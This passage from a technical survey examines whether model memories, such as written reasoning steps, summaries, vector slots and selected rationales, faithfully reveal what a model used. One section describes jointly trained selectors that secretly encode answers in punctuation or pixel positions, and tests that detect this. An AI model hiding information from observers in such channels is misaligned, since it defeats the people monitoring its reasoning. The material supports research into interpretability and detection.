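They also left the words unchanged and replaced the vectors at the written step with those from a run in which the step named the other entity. At layer 8 of 36, this produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when they patched a random position. Patching the original fact in the prompt worked 83% of the time, so the written step had nearly as much influence as the fact itself. By layer 20 the patch had no effect, presumably because information from the step had already reached later tokens through lower layers.

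Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how faithful the reasoning is. The gap between text editing and patching was widest on two-hop questions, at 20.2 points, and narrowed to 6.6 points at six hops. But patching one layer leaves the original entity in the layers below, where later tokens can still attend to it, so patching may underestimate faithfulness. Text editing is the more relevant test for a token memory because it directly measures what happens when the words change.

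The smaller Qwen3 1.7B does not fit the simple rule that written steps matter more on harder tasks. Patching a step gave the predicted answer in 68.4% of cases at two hops but only 29.7% at six, while the 4-billion-parameter model stayed between 75% and 79%. Editing the text gave higher figures than patching for the small model too, by 9 to 19 points. The experiment used only the 120 of the small model's 250 runs that were correct and properly formatted. Some of its correct answers on long chains may have come from shortcuts, which would make the steps look less important.

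These are two small models from one family, working on artificial lookups where each step is a single name. In mathematics or programming, a researcher often can't say what answer an altered step should produce. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) mentions a newer approach that trains a linear probe to tell faithful reasoning from unfaithful. A probe would take less computation to run, but someone first has to label its training examples, and the labels can only be as reliable as the test used to assign them.

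### Replacing reasoning with summaries

Reasoning on a hard problem can run to tens of thousands of tokens, which uses a lot of computer memory. Some systems therefore keep only a summary of each stage. In *MEMENTO*, Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary after each one. In the training data, blocks averaged 1,150 tokens and summaries averaged 194. After each summary, the system removes the block, so later tokens can attend only to the summary. Accuracy fell only slightly in the largest model, from 75.2% to 72.6% on a 2026 mathematics competition.

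An observer who reads only the summary can miss information that survives from a block, because the model computes the summary's keys and values while it can still see the block, and the system keeps them afterwards. When Kontonis and colleagues recomputed these vectors from the same summaries without the blocks, accuracy on the 2024 competition fell by 15 percentage points. Probes could also recover information about a block that wasn't in its summary.

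Some of that drop may come from giving the model vectors unlike those it had in training. But the probes suggest that there is a real second channel, the same one that could make a repeated "the" useful to a translator. Levy and colleagues could treat saved vectors as redundant because an ordinary model can recompute them from the full text. Here the system has removed part of that text, so the visible words no longer determine the vectors.

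*AbridgeKV* (2026) contrasts written summaries with LightThinker, an earlier system that compresses each thought into a few learned vectors. LightThinker sometimes lost numbers it needed. In one school mathematics problem, it should have kept 8,000, 4,000 and 24,000, but it kept only the last two, and its final answer was wrong.

Its successor keeps both a summary and the original. In LightThinker++, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in a paper of that name, the model manages its memory with three commands. *Commit* stores a finished step and leaves only its summary in view, *expand* brings back the full text, and *fold* hides it again. At any time *t*, what the model sees of step *k* is

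$$m_k^{(t)} = \begin{cases} Z_k & \text{if the step is archived} \\ R_k & \text{if the step is open} \end{cases}$$

where $Z_k$ is the summary and $R_k$ the full reasoning. In one example, the model had worked out that John has two Lego sets, but the summary didn't preserve this reliably. It expanded the earlier step, found the number and carried on.

The option to reopen steps makes a large difference to accuracy. The table shows averages over four question sets for versions of Qwen2.5 7B.

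| What the model can see | Accuracy | Peak number of tokens in view |
|---|---|---|
| All of its reasoning | 59.6% | 3,120 |
| Summaries only | 53.6% | 811 |
| Summaries, with the option to reopen steps | 60.0% | 940 |

Reopening steps also helped a larger model that Zhu and colleagues trained to search the web, but with this model, summaries alone also did better than keeping everything in view. On one benchmark, the model solved 38.3% of tasks without memory commands, 41.7% with *commit* alone and 44.0% with all three commands.

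The commands give an observer a useful log, because if the model archives a step and never reopens it, the model can't have read that step's full text when writing later ones. LightThinker++ appears to assemble a new text prompt after each command. If so, the vectors of a deleted passage don't survive as they do in MEMENTO, and only the question, the summaries and the reopened steps carry information from one stage to the next. The summaries and reopened steps could still carry it in ways that a reader doesn't recognise, as in the Catalan list with 10 added to every number.

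The model may *expand* some steps out of habit rather than because it needs the missing detail, since Zhu and colleagues trained it only on examples that used all three commands. *Expand* and *fold* made up 5.8% of commands on MMLU and 21.5% on the harder GPQA, which Zhu and colleagues interpret as adaptation to difficulty. A researcher could check whether the model uses the text that comes back by altering it, for example by giving John three Lego sets instead of two, and seeing whether the final answer changes to match. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy, speed and token use, and their main experiments don't include such a test.

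## Memory slots that hold vectors instead of words

MEMENTO keeps a written summary alongside vectors that contain information missing from the summary. Many other designs store only vectors. An observer can still see which slots the model attends to and when their contents change. How much this reveals depends on how closely each slot is tied to a particular piece of text.

### One sentence in each slot

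*End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015), published two years before the transformer, describes a network that answers bAbI questions about short stories. Each slot is closely tied to the text because it holds one sentence of the story. The network learned from questions and answers, without labels showing which sentences supported each answer.

To fill slot *i*, the network adds up learned vectors for the words in the sentence, which gives $m_i$. A second set of word vectors gives $c_i$ for the same sentence. The question becomes a vector $u$ in the same way. In each hop, the network compares $u$ with every slot and adds a weighted average of the slots to it:

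$$p_i = \text{softmax}(u \cdot m_i), \qquad o = \sum_i p_i\, c_i, \qquad u \leftarrow u + o$$

After three hops, a final layer turns $u$ into a score for each possible answer. A slot holds 20 or 50 numbers, depending on the version, and a person can't interpret them. But each slot comes from a single sentence, so the observer can read that sentence instead. The table shows the weights for the question "What color is Greg?", which the network correctly answered with "yellow".

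| Sentence | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brian is a frog. | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.00 |
| Lily is gray. | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Brian is yellow. | 0.07 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Julius is green. | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Greg is a frog. | 0.76 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

The weights look like a chain of reasoning: Greg is a frog, Brian is a frog too, and Brian is yellow. There is good reason to take them more seriously than a transformer's attention weights, because a slot's vector depends only on its own sentence and that sentence's place in the story. The story also affects the answer only through the weighted averages, so a sentence with a weight near zero in all three hops contributed almost nothing. In the dispute over whether attention weights explain a model's output, the weights were also most informative in models that did not mix information between words before applying attention.

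On questions with two supporting facts, adding a second hop also cut the network's error rate from 62.0% to 15.6%.

A slot can still hold less information than the sentence an observer reads. Adding up word vectors loses their order, so "The kitchen is north of the bedroom" and "The bedroom is north of the kitchen" produce the same slot. Sukhbaatar and colleagues fixed this by scaling each word's vector according to its position in the sentence, which cut errors on questions of this kind from 32.0% to 3.8%. Without the fix, someone inspecting the network would have seen the correct sentence get the weight, with no sign that the slot didn't record which room was north of the other.

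The weights also don't show whether the network correctly combines the sentences it has found. One story consists of "The red square is below the red sphere" and "The red sphere is below the triangle". Asked whether the triangle is above the red square, the network incorrectly answered no, even though it had given substantial weight to both sentences (0.37 and 0.63 in the first hop, 0.95 and 0.05 in the second, 0.58 and 0.43 in the third). These weights are only weak evidence that the network can find the relevant sentences, because the story has no others.

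That version of the network got 40.7% of such questions wrong, compared with about half for guessing. A larger version with a nonlinear step after each hop got 18.6% wrong. The difficulty was probably in processing the sentences rather than finding them.

In another failure, the weights do seem to show the source of the mistake. The question asked how to get from the kitchen to the bedroom, and the correct route was south to the garden, then west. The network put all its weight on "The hallway is north of the kitchen" in all three hops and answered "north, north". These weights would score zero on relevance, yet they are more useful to an observer than the well-placed ones in the triangle story. Changing "north" to "east" in that sentence would test whether the answer came from it.

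### Slots that belong to no word

Burtsev and colleagues gave up the link between a slot and a piece of text. For translation from German to English, they put 10 or 20 learned vectors in front of the German sentence and ran everything through the usual encoder layers:

$$X = [X^{\text{mem}};\, X^{\text{seq}}]$$

The vectors in $X^{\text{mem}}$ start out the same for every sentence. From the first layer on, the slots attend to the words and to one another, so they take in content from the sentence. The words can attend to the slots too, and the decoder can attend to both.

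The researchers tested whether the trained models needed their memory by changing the number of slots and translating again without further training. A model trained with no memory scored 24.65 BLEU.

| Slots when translating | Trained with 10 slots | Trained with 20 slots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.75 | 3.87 |
| 2 | 15.91 | 8.58 |
| 5 | 18.22 | 9.75 |
| 10 | 25.07 | 14.51 |
| 20 | 12.39 | 25.58 |
| 30 | 7.87 | 7.51 |

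Removing all ten slots lowered the first model's score by 13.3 points, and Burtsev and colleagues rightly conclude that the presence of memory is critical when the model translates. But the drop can't measure what the slots contained. Training with ten slots had gained only 0.42 points over training with none, so a model can translate nearly as well without whatever they hold. Adding 20 slots removed no stored information, yet it lowered the score more than removing all ten did. Both models did best with exactly the number of slots they were trained with, and the simplest explanation is that any other number was unfamiliar.

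A further experiment supports this. They increased a smaller model's memory from five slots to 20 in three stages, training it a little more after each one. Its score rose from 19.17 to 19.41. The additional training may account for the small gain, but extra slots evidently do no harm once the model has been trained with them.

Patching would test whether the content of the slots matters while keeping their number fixed. A researcher could copy the slots from the translation of a medical sentence into the translation of a sentence about technology. If "medicine" appeared in the result, the model would be using what the slots hold. The lesions can't show whether the model uses that content or only needs the ten extra positions.

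Burtsev and colleagues used attention maps to study what the slots contain. In one example, the input is a German sentence about long short-term memory (LSTM). In one third-layer head, the slots attend to "Technik", "Entwicklung" and "Intelligenz". The researchers interpret this as writing those words to memory. However, the attended words are not necessarily a list of stored words like GEMFormer's, because by the third layer the vector at "Technik" may already carry information from its neighbours, and in later layers the slots exchange content among themselves.

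They also noticed that the model seemed to divide its ten slots into three blocks and treat the slots within a block alike. They speculate that the model reduces errors by averaging over a block when it reads. If so, there may be no good way to say what a single slot holds.

### Twelve symbols in six slots

Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, used the same kind of slot to carry information through texts too long to process at once. Their model works through a text in segments:

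1. Put the memory vectors both before and after the tokens of the segment.
2. Run the whole sequence through the transformer. The tokens can attend to the copy in front, which holds what earlier segments left behind. The copy at the end can attend to the tokens and take in new information.
3. Use the output vectors of the copy at the end as the memory for the next segment.

In one test, the model had to reverse a random sequence of symbols. The segments were 12 symbols long and the memory had six slots, yet the model's average per-symbol accuracy was 100%.

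Six slots that hold one symbol each can't reliably store a sequence of 12 symbols. With an alphabet of ten, for example, the slots have a million possible states, but there are a trillion possible sequences. Most sequences would be lost unless the vocabulary had single tokens for whole groups of symbols. A vector has room for much more than one symbol, so at least some slots must have held information about several. Each slot might hold two symbols, or every slot might hold a little information about all 12, and an observer can't assume either.

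Memory vectors can also store information from ordinary text compactly. Bulatov and colleagues trained models to predict Wikipedia text in segments of 50 tokens and measured perplexity, a score for prediction error. Perplexity was 39.05 with no link between segments and 28.4 with a single memory vector linking them. Transformer-XL, an earlier design that saves the vectors of previous tokens at every layer, needed ten saved positions, or 160 vectors in a 16-layer model, to reach 28.98. This efficiency is the main attraction of vector slots, but it also makes them hard to read.

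As in GEMFormer, any information from earlier segments has to pass through the memory. But an observer can't rule things out by looking at six dense vectors, the way they can with GEMFormer's list of words.

### What happens when a fact appears

The memory may still show when the model has stored something important. For *In Search of Needles in a 11M Haystack*, Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues (2024) added 16 of these slots to GPT-2 and trained it on BABILong's mixture of bAbI facts and book text. They then took one text containing two facts and compared the memory's state after each segment with its state after each of the other segments.

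The memory stayed close to its initial state while the model read only the book, and changed visibly when a fact appeared. The pattern was the same in versions of 16,000 and 128,000 tokens. Attention maps also showed the slots attending to the fact when it appeared, and the model attending to the slots when it reached the question.

Kuratov and colleagues conclude that the model learned to pick out facts and keep them until they are needed. The comparison of states covers a single text and supports only part of this conclusion. It shows that the memory changed, but a memory that recorded only "a sentence about someone going somewhere" would change at the same moments as one that recorded "Mary travelled to the office". Kuratov and colleagues point out in *BABILong* that the bAbI sentences use so few names and objects that a model trained on them can quickly learn which words signal a fact.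 The change might be partly a response to those words.

The model's accuracy is better evidence about what the slots contain. If a fact is in an early segment and the question is in the last one, only the slots connect them. A model that answers such questions far more often than chance must have carried the fact in its memory and used it. These models did so on questions with one supporting fact, even in texts hundreds of times longer than those they were trained on. So the memory passes the tests of relevance and use on this task, although it is unreadable and an observer cannot tell which fact it holds for a given text.

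One variant is slightly easier to inspect. It saves the memory state after every segment, and each slot can attend to all the earlier states. The attention weights then point to a segment, whose text a person can read. But the state saved after segment 40 may still contain a fact from segment 3, so the weights may point to the wrong passage.

### Labels for three slots

Another approach is to have a language model describe what each slot does. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LM2*, tried this on a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 2,048 memory slots of 2,048 numbers each. The tokens attend to the slots in every one of its 16 layers. Learned gates then decide how much of the old content to keep and how much new content to add:

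$$M_{t+1} = g_{\text{in}} \cdot \tanh(E_{\text{mem}}) + g_{\text{forget}} \cdot M_t$$

Here $M_t$ is the memory at layer *t*, and $E_{\text{mem}}$ is the result of the tokens attending to it. The gates $g_{\text{in}}$ and $g_{\text{forget}}$ take values between 0 and 1. The tokens also attend to each other as usual, so information can always reach the answer without passing through the memory.

The memory seems to help. On bAbI questions without any filler text, LM2 averaged 92.5%, while an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained on the same data, averaged 75.0%. With 8,000 or more tokens of text, LM2 averaged 39.9% and the ordinary transformer 31.2%.

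Kang and colleagues produced the labels with Neuron Explainer, a method for describing single neurons. A language model writes a description of a neuron based on where that neuron is active. The method then predicts the neuron's activity from the description alone and scores the description by how well the prediction matches the real activity.

They applied it to three of the 2,048 slots, about 0.15%, on a single input text. The text was a multiple-choice question about photosynthesis, preceded by worked examples. They ranked the slots by relevance and took two from the top and one from the bottom:

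| Slot | Selected as | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1679 | Relevant | Factual information and the structure of questions and answers |
| 1684 | Relevant | "Specific elements within the input text", such as "Options:" and "Answer:" |
| 1 | Irrelevant | Mostly negative values, so not detecting what it was meant to detect |

Kang and colleagues infer that slot 1679 specialises in retrieving facts and that slot 1684 helps the model to follow the layout of a question. I don't think the evidence supports either claim. They report no interventions on the slots, and they don't report the description scores that would show whether a label is any good. A label based on one text also can't show whether a slot does the same thing in other texts. The description of slot 1684 would fit almost anything, and the mention of "Options:" and "Answer:" comes from their interpretation of it. For slot 1, a negative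 number in a vector can affect later layers just as much as a positive one.

A simple way to test the labels would be to reset individual slots. If slot 1684 tracks the layout, resetting it should make the model worse at questions with listed options without affecting its performance on plain text. Resetting a random slot would serve as a control. The test would be difficult on MMLU, the benchmark the photosynthesis question came from, because LM2 answered only 29.4% of its questions correctly, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

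They also looked at which tokens interacted most with the memory on this text. At first these included "France" and "Paris", which had nothing to do with the question. After several updates, words related to photosynthesis replaced them. This suggests that the memory adapts to the question, but it is again one example, and it shows where the attention went, not what the slots stored.

### Spare slots as working space

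Some designers add slots without expecting them to store anything in particular. Darcet and colleagues found that image transformers were using patches of plain background for internal computations, which gave those patches unusually long vectors. Sapunov (2026), in *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, recounts that they solved this by adding register tokens, learned vectors that correspond to no part of the image. The long vectors moved to the registers, and the image's attention maps became clean.

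Registers work the same way as the slots of Burtsev and colleagues. Nobody can read a register, but adding registers makes the positions that correspond to parts of the image easier to interpret. If vector slots had a similar benefit in text, that would be a reason to add them to a model even if their contents stay opaque.

Sapunov studied such slots in a small network that solves very hard Sudoku puzzles. It has one transformer layer, which it applies up to 18 times, and the slots persist from one step to the next. He trained a separate network for each number of slots, three times over:

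| Slots | Puzzles solved in each of three runs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3%, 2.6%, 2.7% |
| 4 | 55.5%, 55.8%, 5.4% |
| 8 | 56.6%, 57.7%, 57.9% |
| 16 | 57.7%, 56.5%, 56.6% |
| 32 | 57.4%, 57.4%, 54.4% |
| 64 | 56.7%, 54.9%, 4.5% |

Unlike the lesions in the translation model, this comparison is fair, because the networks without memory were trained without slots and never learned to depend on them. This network clearly needs the extra space. Sapunov notes that other recursive networks solve the same puzzles without such slots, so the need is specific to his design.

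The slots also seem to replace some computation. When he penalised the network for every step, it took an average of 11.6 steps with eight slots and 8.3 with 64, and it solved nearly as many puzzles with 64. One would expect this if the network used the slots as scratch paper, although he ran the comparison only once for each number of slots. The slots can help the network in this way whether or not people can interpret what they hold.

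He assigned roles to the attention heads according to where their attention went. In one head, the puzzle's cells directed 34% of their attention to memory, so he calls it a memory reader. In two others, the cells directed almost no attention to memory and followed patterns that match the rules of Sudoku. He calls two more heads "memory writers" and explains that memory broadcasts to the puzzle through them. But in these heads the slots attend to the cells, so information flows from the puzzle into memory, which fits the name but is the reverse of his explanation. This mistake is easy to make when a role is inferred from attention weights and no experiment checks it.

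### Memory for a text and memory for general knowledge

The word "memory" also covers stores whose contents don't depend on the current input. Training puts general knowledge into a model's parameters, while the facts of a particular document arrive with the input. Some designs give the general knowledge its own slots. Sapunov describes a 2026 design by Frey and colleagues in which each layer has a bank of learned vectors and all layers share another. The model retrieves from the banks by attention, but their contents stay fixed after training.

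In that design, the banks mainly helped with common-sense questions, while repeating layers helped with mathematics and cut the prediction error on mathematical text by 22%. Frey and colleagues explain this as a difference between how much a model can store and how well it can work with what it stores.

In the translation model of Burtsev and colleagues, the slots begin as learned vectors that are the same for every sentence, then fill with content from the input sentence. Removing a slot removes both the learned vector and that content, which is another reason we can learn little from the lesions about what the model had stored from a given text.

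A researcher could label an entry in a fixed bank once, test the label on thousands of texts and keep using it. But they would have to decode slots that hold the current input again for every text, and a label from one text, like the labels for LM2, may not apply to the next.

Even a perfectly labelled memory bank would not show what a model took from a document. In a model with both kinds of memory, the slots for the current text might hold "American" for both Derrickson and Wood, while the model took its answer from an entry about film directors that it learned in training.

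## Models that must answer from the memory alone

GEMFormer reads the document alongside its memory, so a fact can reach the answer without entering a memory slot. Several designs prevent this by having one network read the whole document and select some words, and a second network answer from those words alone. The selected words serve as the memory, and they are all the second network receives about the document. But the first network may do much of the reasoning itself when it selects them.

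### Selecting a few words and discarding the rest

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, built an early model of this kind. They called the selected words a rationale. A selector marks each word *t* with $z_t = 1$ to keep it or 0 to drop it, and a predictor sees only the kept words. Nobody tells the selector which words to keep. The two networks train together to reduce a single cost:

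$$\text{cost} = \lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the prediction and $y$ is the correct value. The second term adds a penalty for every word kept, and the third adds one for every switch between keeping and dropping. Keeping four consecutive words from the middle of a text requires two switches, while keeping four separate words requires eight, so the selector tends to keep phrases.

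Lei and colleagues tested the model on beer reviews that rate appearance, smell and palate separately. When the model kept 14% of the words to predict the appearance rating, 96.3% of those words came from sentences about appearance, compared with 80.6% of the words that an attention model weighted most heavily. The researchers had made the task easier by training on reviews whose ratings for different aspects were less correlated than usual.

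Training the two networks together is erratic, because a word is either in or out and small adjustments to the selector have no gradual effect. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, separated the steps in a method called FRESH. (The group included both Jain and Wallace, the critics of attention as explanation.)

1. Train an ordinary BERT model on the full text.
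2. Score each word by its attention weight or its gradient.
3. Keep the highest-scoring words, or the highest-scoring passage of a fixed length.
4. Train a new BERT model on the kept text only.

The scores don't have to explain the first model faithfully. If attention selects a useless word, the second model receives it and an observer can see it. The table compares the F1 scores of each method's best variant for each task.

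| Task | Text kept | Full text | FRESH | Method of Lei and colleagues, with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Results of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Reading comprehension (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.64 |

FRESH scores one to nine points lower than the full-text model. The gap is largest on single sentences, which average 17 words, so the predictor gets only three or four words. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) reports that FRESH, using a different way of scoring words, slightly outscored the full-text model on Yelp reviews, 97.1 to 96.9.

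A model that sees only the selected words can score close to the full-text model even if those words don't contain the evidence. Jain and colleagues also asked people to do the tasks from the selected passages. On MultiRC, people were right 69% of the time with passages from FRESH, 65% with random passages and 87% with passages chosen by human annotators. FRESH had apparently missed much of the evidence, and the full-text model wasn't good at finding it either.

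Jain and colleagues state that their guarantee covers which part of the document the predictor used, but not why the selector chose that part or how the predictor turned it into an answer.

### Answering multi-hop questions from selected sentences

A few words are often enough to classify a review, but a multi-hop question needs facts from different places. In *A Simple Yet Strong Pipeline for HotpotQA*, Groeneveld, Khot and colleagues (2020) introduced QUARK, which scores each sentence without using the other paragraphs. It selects the highest-scoring sentences until they and the question fill 508 word-pieces, and a BERT model answers from that text. QUARK's answer F1 on HotpotQA was 81.2, compared with 79.7 for a more complex BERT system that connected entities, sentences and paragraphs in a graph.

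HotpotQA documents average 1,106 tokens, and QUARK's selection may let the answering model see nearly half of one. BERT can't read the whole document at once, so there is no full-text score for the same model.

The supporting sentences that QUARK reports also differ from the ones it answered from. After QUARK has an answer, another BERT model scores the sentences again with that answer as part of its input. This raised the F1 for supporting facts from 85.4 to 87.0, but it means the reported sentences justify the answer after the fact. To see what the answering model read, an observer has to look at the longer set of sentences that model was given.

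Zhao, Chiu and colleagues (2023), in *HOP, UNION, GENERATE*, keep the two together. Their model, HUG, selects a set of documents $d$, then a set of sentences $z_i$ from each document, and generates the answer $y$ from the question $x$ and the selected sentences $z$:

$$p(d, z, y \mid x) = p(d \mid x)\; \prod_i p(z_i \mid d_i, x)\; p(y \mid z, x)$$

One example question asks for the premiere date of the second season of the series Emily Beecham is best known for. The article about Beecham names the series, *Into the Badlands*, and the article about the series gives the date. HUG scores documents as a set, so the second article can score higher because it fits with the first. QUARK and GEMFormer don't score documents this way. Zhao and colleagues trained HUG without labels for the supporting sentences. They report that it selected those sentences more accurately than earlier methods trained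 without such labels, and that its answers were about as accurate as theirs.

Newer language models can work under similar restrictions, as with the shortened prompts of PC-SubMax and the summaries that LightThinker++ keeps in view.

### A comma for yes and a full stop for no

The main objection to these designs is that the selector may work out the answer itself and signal it to the predictor through the words it chooses to keep. If the two train together on questions like the one about Derrickson and Wood, the selector could learn to keep only a comma when the answer is yes and only a full stop when it is no. The predictor would then only have to learn what each mark stands for.

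| The document | Evidence the selector could keep | Signal it could keep instead | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both men are American | Derrickson, American, Wood, American | a comma | Yes |
| Derrickson is American, Wood is British | Derrickson, American, Wood, British | a full stop | No |

When four separate words and one comma both lead to the right answer, the cost function of Lei and colleagues favours using the comma as a signal. In the beer experiments, they set $\lambda_2$ to twice $\lambda_1$, so the penalty is $4\lambda_1 + 8 \times 2\lambda_1 = 20\lambda_1$ for the four words and $\lambda_1 + 2 \times 2\lambda_1 = 5\lambda_1$ for the comma.

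Suppose a selector reads a document and passes only a comma to the predictor as memory. A person can read the comma, but the selector did all the reasoning, and the memory contains none of it. Replacing the comma with a full stop would change the answer, but a person couldn't predict that from what a full stop means.

A signal made of ordinary words would be harder to notice than a lone comma. For example, the selector might keep the names and nationalities when the answer is yes, and the names and birth years when it is no. A memory with "Derrickson", "American", "Wood" and "American" would then look like good evidence, even though the predictor's answer depended only on the presence of nationalities. Changing one "American" to "Canadian" in the memory would expose this, because the predictor would still answer yes.

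*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) described a punctuation code of this kind and gave an example of a selection that had degenerated in practice. A reviewer had written that a beer looked "pretty gross, actually, like swamp water". One model classified the review as negative and kept only ". looks", "no" and "no" as its explanation. Its selector received a predicted label as an extra input. The paper recommends this input for accuracy but notes that it can make signalling worse.

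In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) used an existing method, L2X, to train a selector and a predictor together on images of handwritten digits. The predictor received only one pixel of each image, chosen by the selector, and still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time. One pixel contains almost no information about a digit's shape, but its position can encode which digit the selector identified. Each image has 784 pixels, so the position can encode up to 784 different messages, and ten are enough to identify the digit.

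Jethani and colleagues also proved that the best solution for a jointly trained pair with a length penalty never keeps more than one feature if the input determines the label and there are at least as many input features as possible labels.

To detect signalling, they trained a separate predictor, EVAL-X, on random selections in which each pixel had a 50% chance of being kept. EVAL-X was not trained on the selector's choices, so it can't learn a code from them. When they gave it the single pixels that L2X had chosen, its accuracy was 11.4%, about the same as guessing among ten digits. Accuracy for two other jointly trained methods dropped from about 93% to 50.3% and 56.9%.

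Training a new predictor on the selector's choices would not have been a valid test, because the new predictor could learn the same code. FRESH trains a new predictor this way in its last step. Training gives FRESH's selector no reward for developing a code, since it doesn't depend on how well the new predictor does, but a high score from that predictor can't rule one out.

How easily a memory could carry such signals depends on the model's design and the type of answer. Signalling is unlikely in GEMFormer because its selection doesn't learn directly from the answer, whereas HUG's selector does. When the answer is a date, the selected sentences normally have to contain that date for the model to copy it, but for a yes-or-no question, the choice of sentences alone could signal the answer.

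### A missing first hop

A selector can also leave out part of the reasoning without using a code. Jethani and colleagues give an example involving troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. If troponin is high, heart imaging is the best guide to a patient's risk, and if it is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can check the troponin level and pass on only the appropriate scan. The predictor can then predict well, but the explanation omits the troponin result that determined the choice of scan.

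The first hop of a bridge question has the same role. If the question is when Radiohead's singer was born, a selector could use one sentence to identify Thom Yorke, then keep only the sentence with his date of birth. The predictor would copy the date from that sentence. Everything in the memory would be relevant and used, but the step from the band to the singer would be missing.

In artificial data where one feature determined which of the others mattered, jointly trained methods kept that feature in only 24% to 62% of cases. Training did not reward keeping it, because the predictor could infer from the other selected features which rule to apply.

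### Selectors and predictors that get stuck

Joint training can also settle on poor evidence. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) illustrates this with a two-sentence text in which sentence 1 is more informative. The table shows the prediction error for each combination.

| | Predictor trained on sentence 1 | Predictor trained on sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector keeps sentence 1 | 1 | 10 |
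| Selector keeps sentence 2 | 20 | 2 |

Suppose that training begins with both networks on sentence 2, where the error is 2. If only the selector switches, the error rises to 10, and if only the predictor switches, it rises to 20. Switching gradually doesn't help. If the selector keeps sentence 1 with probability $\pi$, the better of the two predictors has an error of

$$\min\big(\pi + 20(1-\pi),\; 10\pi + 2(1-\pi)\big)$$

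The error climbs from 2 at $\pi = 0$ to 7.3 at $\pi = 2/3$, then falls to 1. The paper proves that the error always has this concave shape when the predictor adapts fully to the selector, so training can get stuck at the end with the higher error.

The paper reproduced the trap with beer reviews. The predictor first trained for 20 epochs on opening sentences, which are usually about appearance, and then trained together with the selector to judge the palate. The selector kept the opening sentence of every test review, although that sentence contained the human-marked evidence in only 0.2% of them. The model still got 75.6% of the verdicts right, probably because a beer that scores well on one aspect tends to score well on others.

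Another experiment added a comma or a full stop to the start of each review, and the choice of mark matched the verdict 80% of the time. The selector again kept the opening sentence of every review when judging the palate, and accuracy was 82.0%. Unlike the earlier code, which the selector created, this clue was in the text. The memory correctly showed what the predictor had read, and a person who looked at it could have spotted the problem.

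### Remedies and their costs

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* adds a third network that tries to predict the answer from the words the selector left out. If $L_p$ is the error from the kept words and $L_c$ the error from the leftovers, the selector pays a penalty of

$$\max(L_p - L_c + h,\; 0)$$

where $h$ is the gap the designers want. Say that $h$ is 0.5 and a selector keeps only a comma. Both nationalities are still among the leftovers, so both errors might be 0.1, and the penalty is 0.5. If the selector keeps the nationalities, $L_c$ might rise to 0.7, and the penalty disappears.

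Requiring the model to answer from the memory alone puts the evidence in the memory but doesn't ensure that the predictor uses it. If a question asks whether two people share a nationality, the selector could keep both nationalities and a comma, and the predictor could still base its answer on the comma. The penalty on length discourages keeping the comma but doesn't rule it out.

REAL-X, a method by Jethani and colleagues, prevents the selector and predictor from developing a shared code. The predictor learns only from random selections, as in EVAL-X, so the selector has to find features that this predictor can use. On the digits, REAL-X was 93.8% accurate, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. EVAL-X still got 86.7% right from REAL-X's selections. In the artificial data, REAL-X kept the deciding feature in every case. When two radiologists ranked the selections of four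 methods on 50 chest X-rays, REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best method 2.29.

The random selections would probably need to be different for long documents. Keeping each token with 50% probability leaves about 500 tokens of a 1,000-token document, so the predictor would get almost no training on memories as small as 50 words.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* proposes A2R, which helps the selector leave a poor solution. During training, A2R adds a second predictor that reads the whole text through attention, and the selector learns from this predictor's errors. A penalty keeps the second predictor's predictions close to those of the first, which sees only the selected words. After training, only the first predictor remains. With the planted punctuation, A2R kept the opening sentence in 29.6% of reviews when the task was to judge the palate,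 compared with 100% for the standard method. After 20 epochs of training on opening sentences, however, A2R still kept them in 97.0% of reviews.

On unaltered reviews, A2R raised the overlap with human-marked evidence about the palate from 51.0 to 58.0, while accuracy rose only from 83.8% to 84.0%, so accuracy appears to be a poor guide to the quality of a selection. Other methods target misleading clues directly. *Rationalization through Concepts* (2021) explains that InvRAT, for instance, tries to rule out words that correlate strongly but spuriously with the output.

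### A bottleneck for vectors

Burtsev and colleagues tried a similar restriction in their German-to-English translation model. In each encoder layer of this bottleneck version, the slots first attend to the words and to each other, and then the words attend only to the slots. Information about one word can therefore reach another word's position only through a slot.

| Small translation model | BLEU |
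|---|---|
| No memory | 19.01 |
| 20 slots, words can attend to one another | 19.14 |
| Bottleneck with 10 slots | 11.20 |
| Bottleneck with 20 slots | 10.41 |
| 20 slots, word vectors stay unchanged in the encoder | 16.45 |

The bottleneck lowered the score by about eight points. Burtsev and colleagues consider two explanations. There may be too few slots to hold all the information that has to pass between words, or the model may be too hard to train, since its encoder has in effect twice as many layers. They think training difficulty was the main cause, because the version with 10 slots learned faster and reached a lower error than the one with 20. If capacity had been the problem, more slots should have helped.

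The last row of the table supports them. In that variant, the encoder updates only the slots and passes the word embeddings to the decoder unchanged. With the same number of slots, it scored six points higher than the bottleneck but still 2.6 points below the model without memory. Limited capacity may account for some of that gap.

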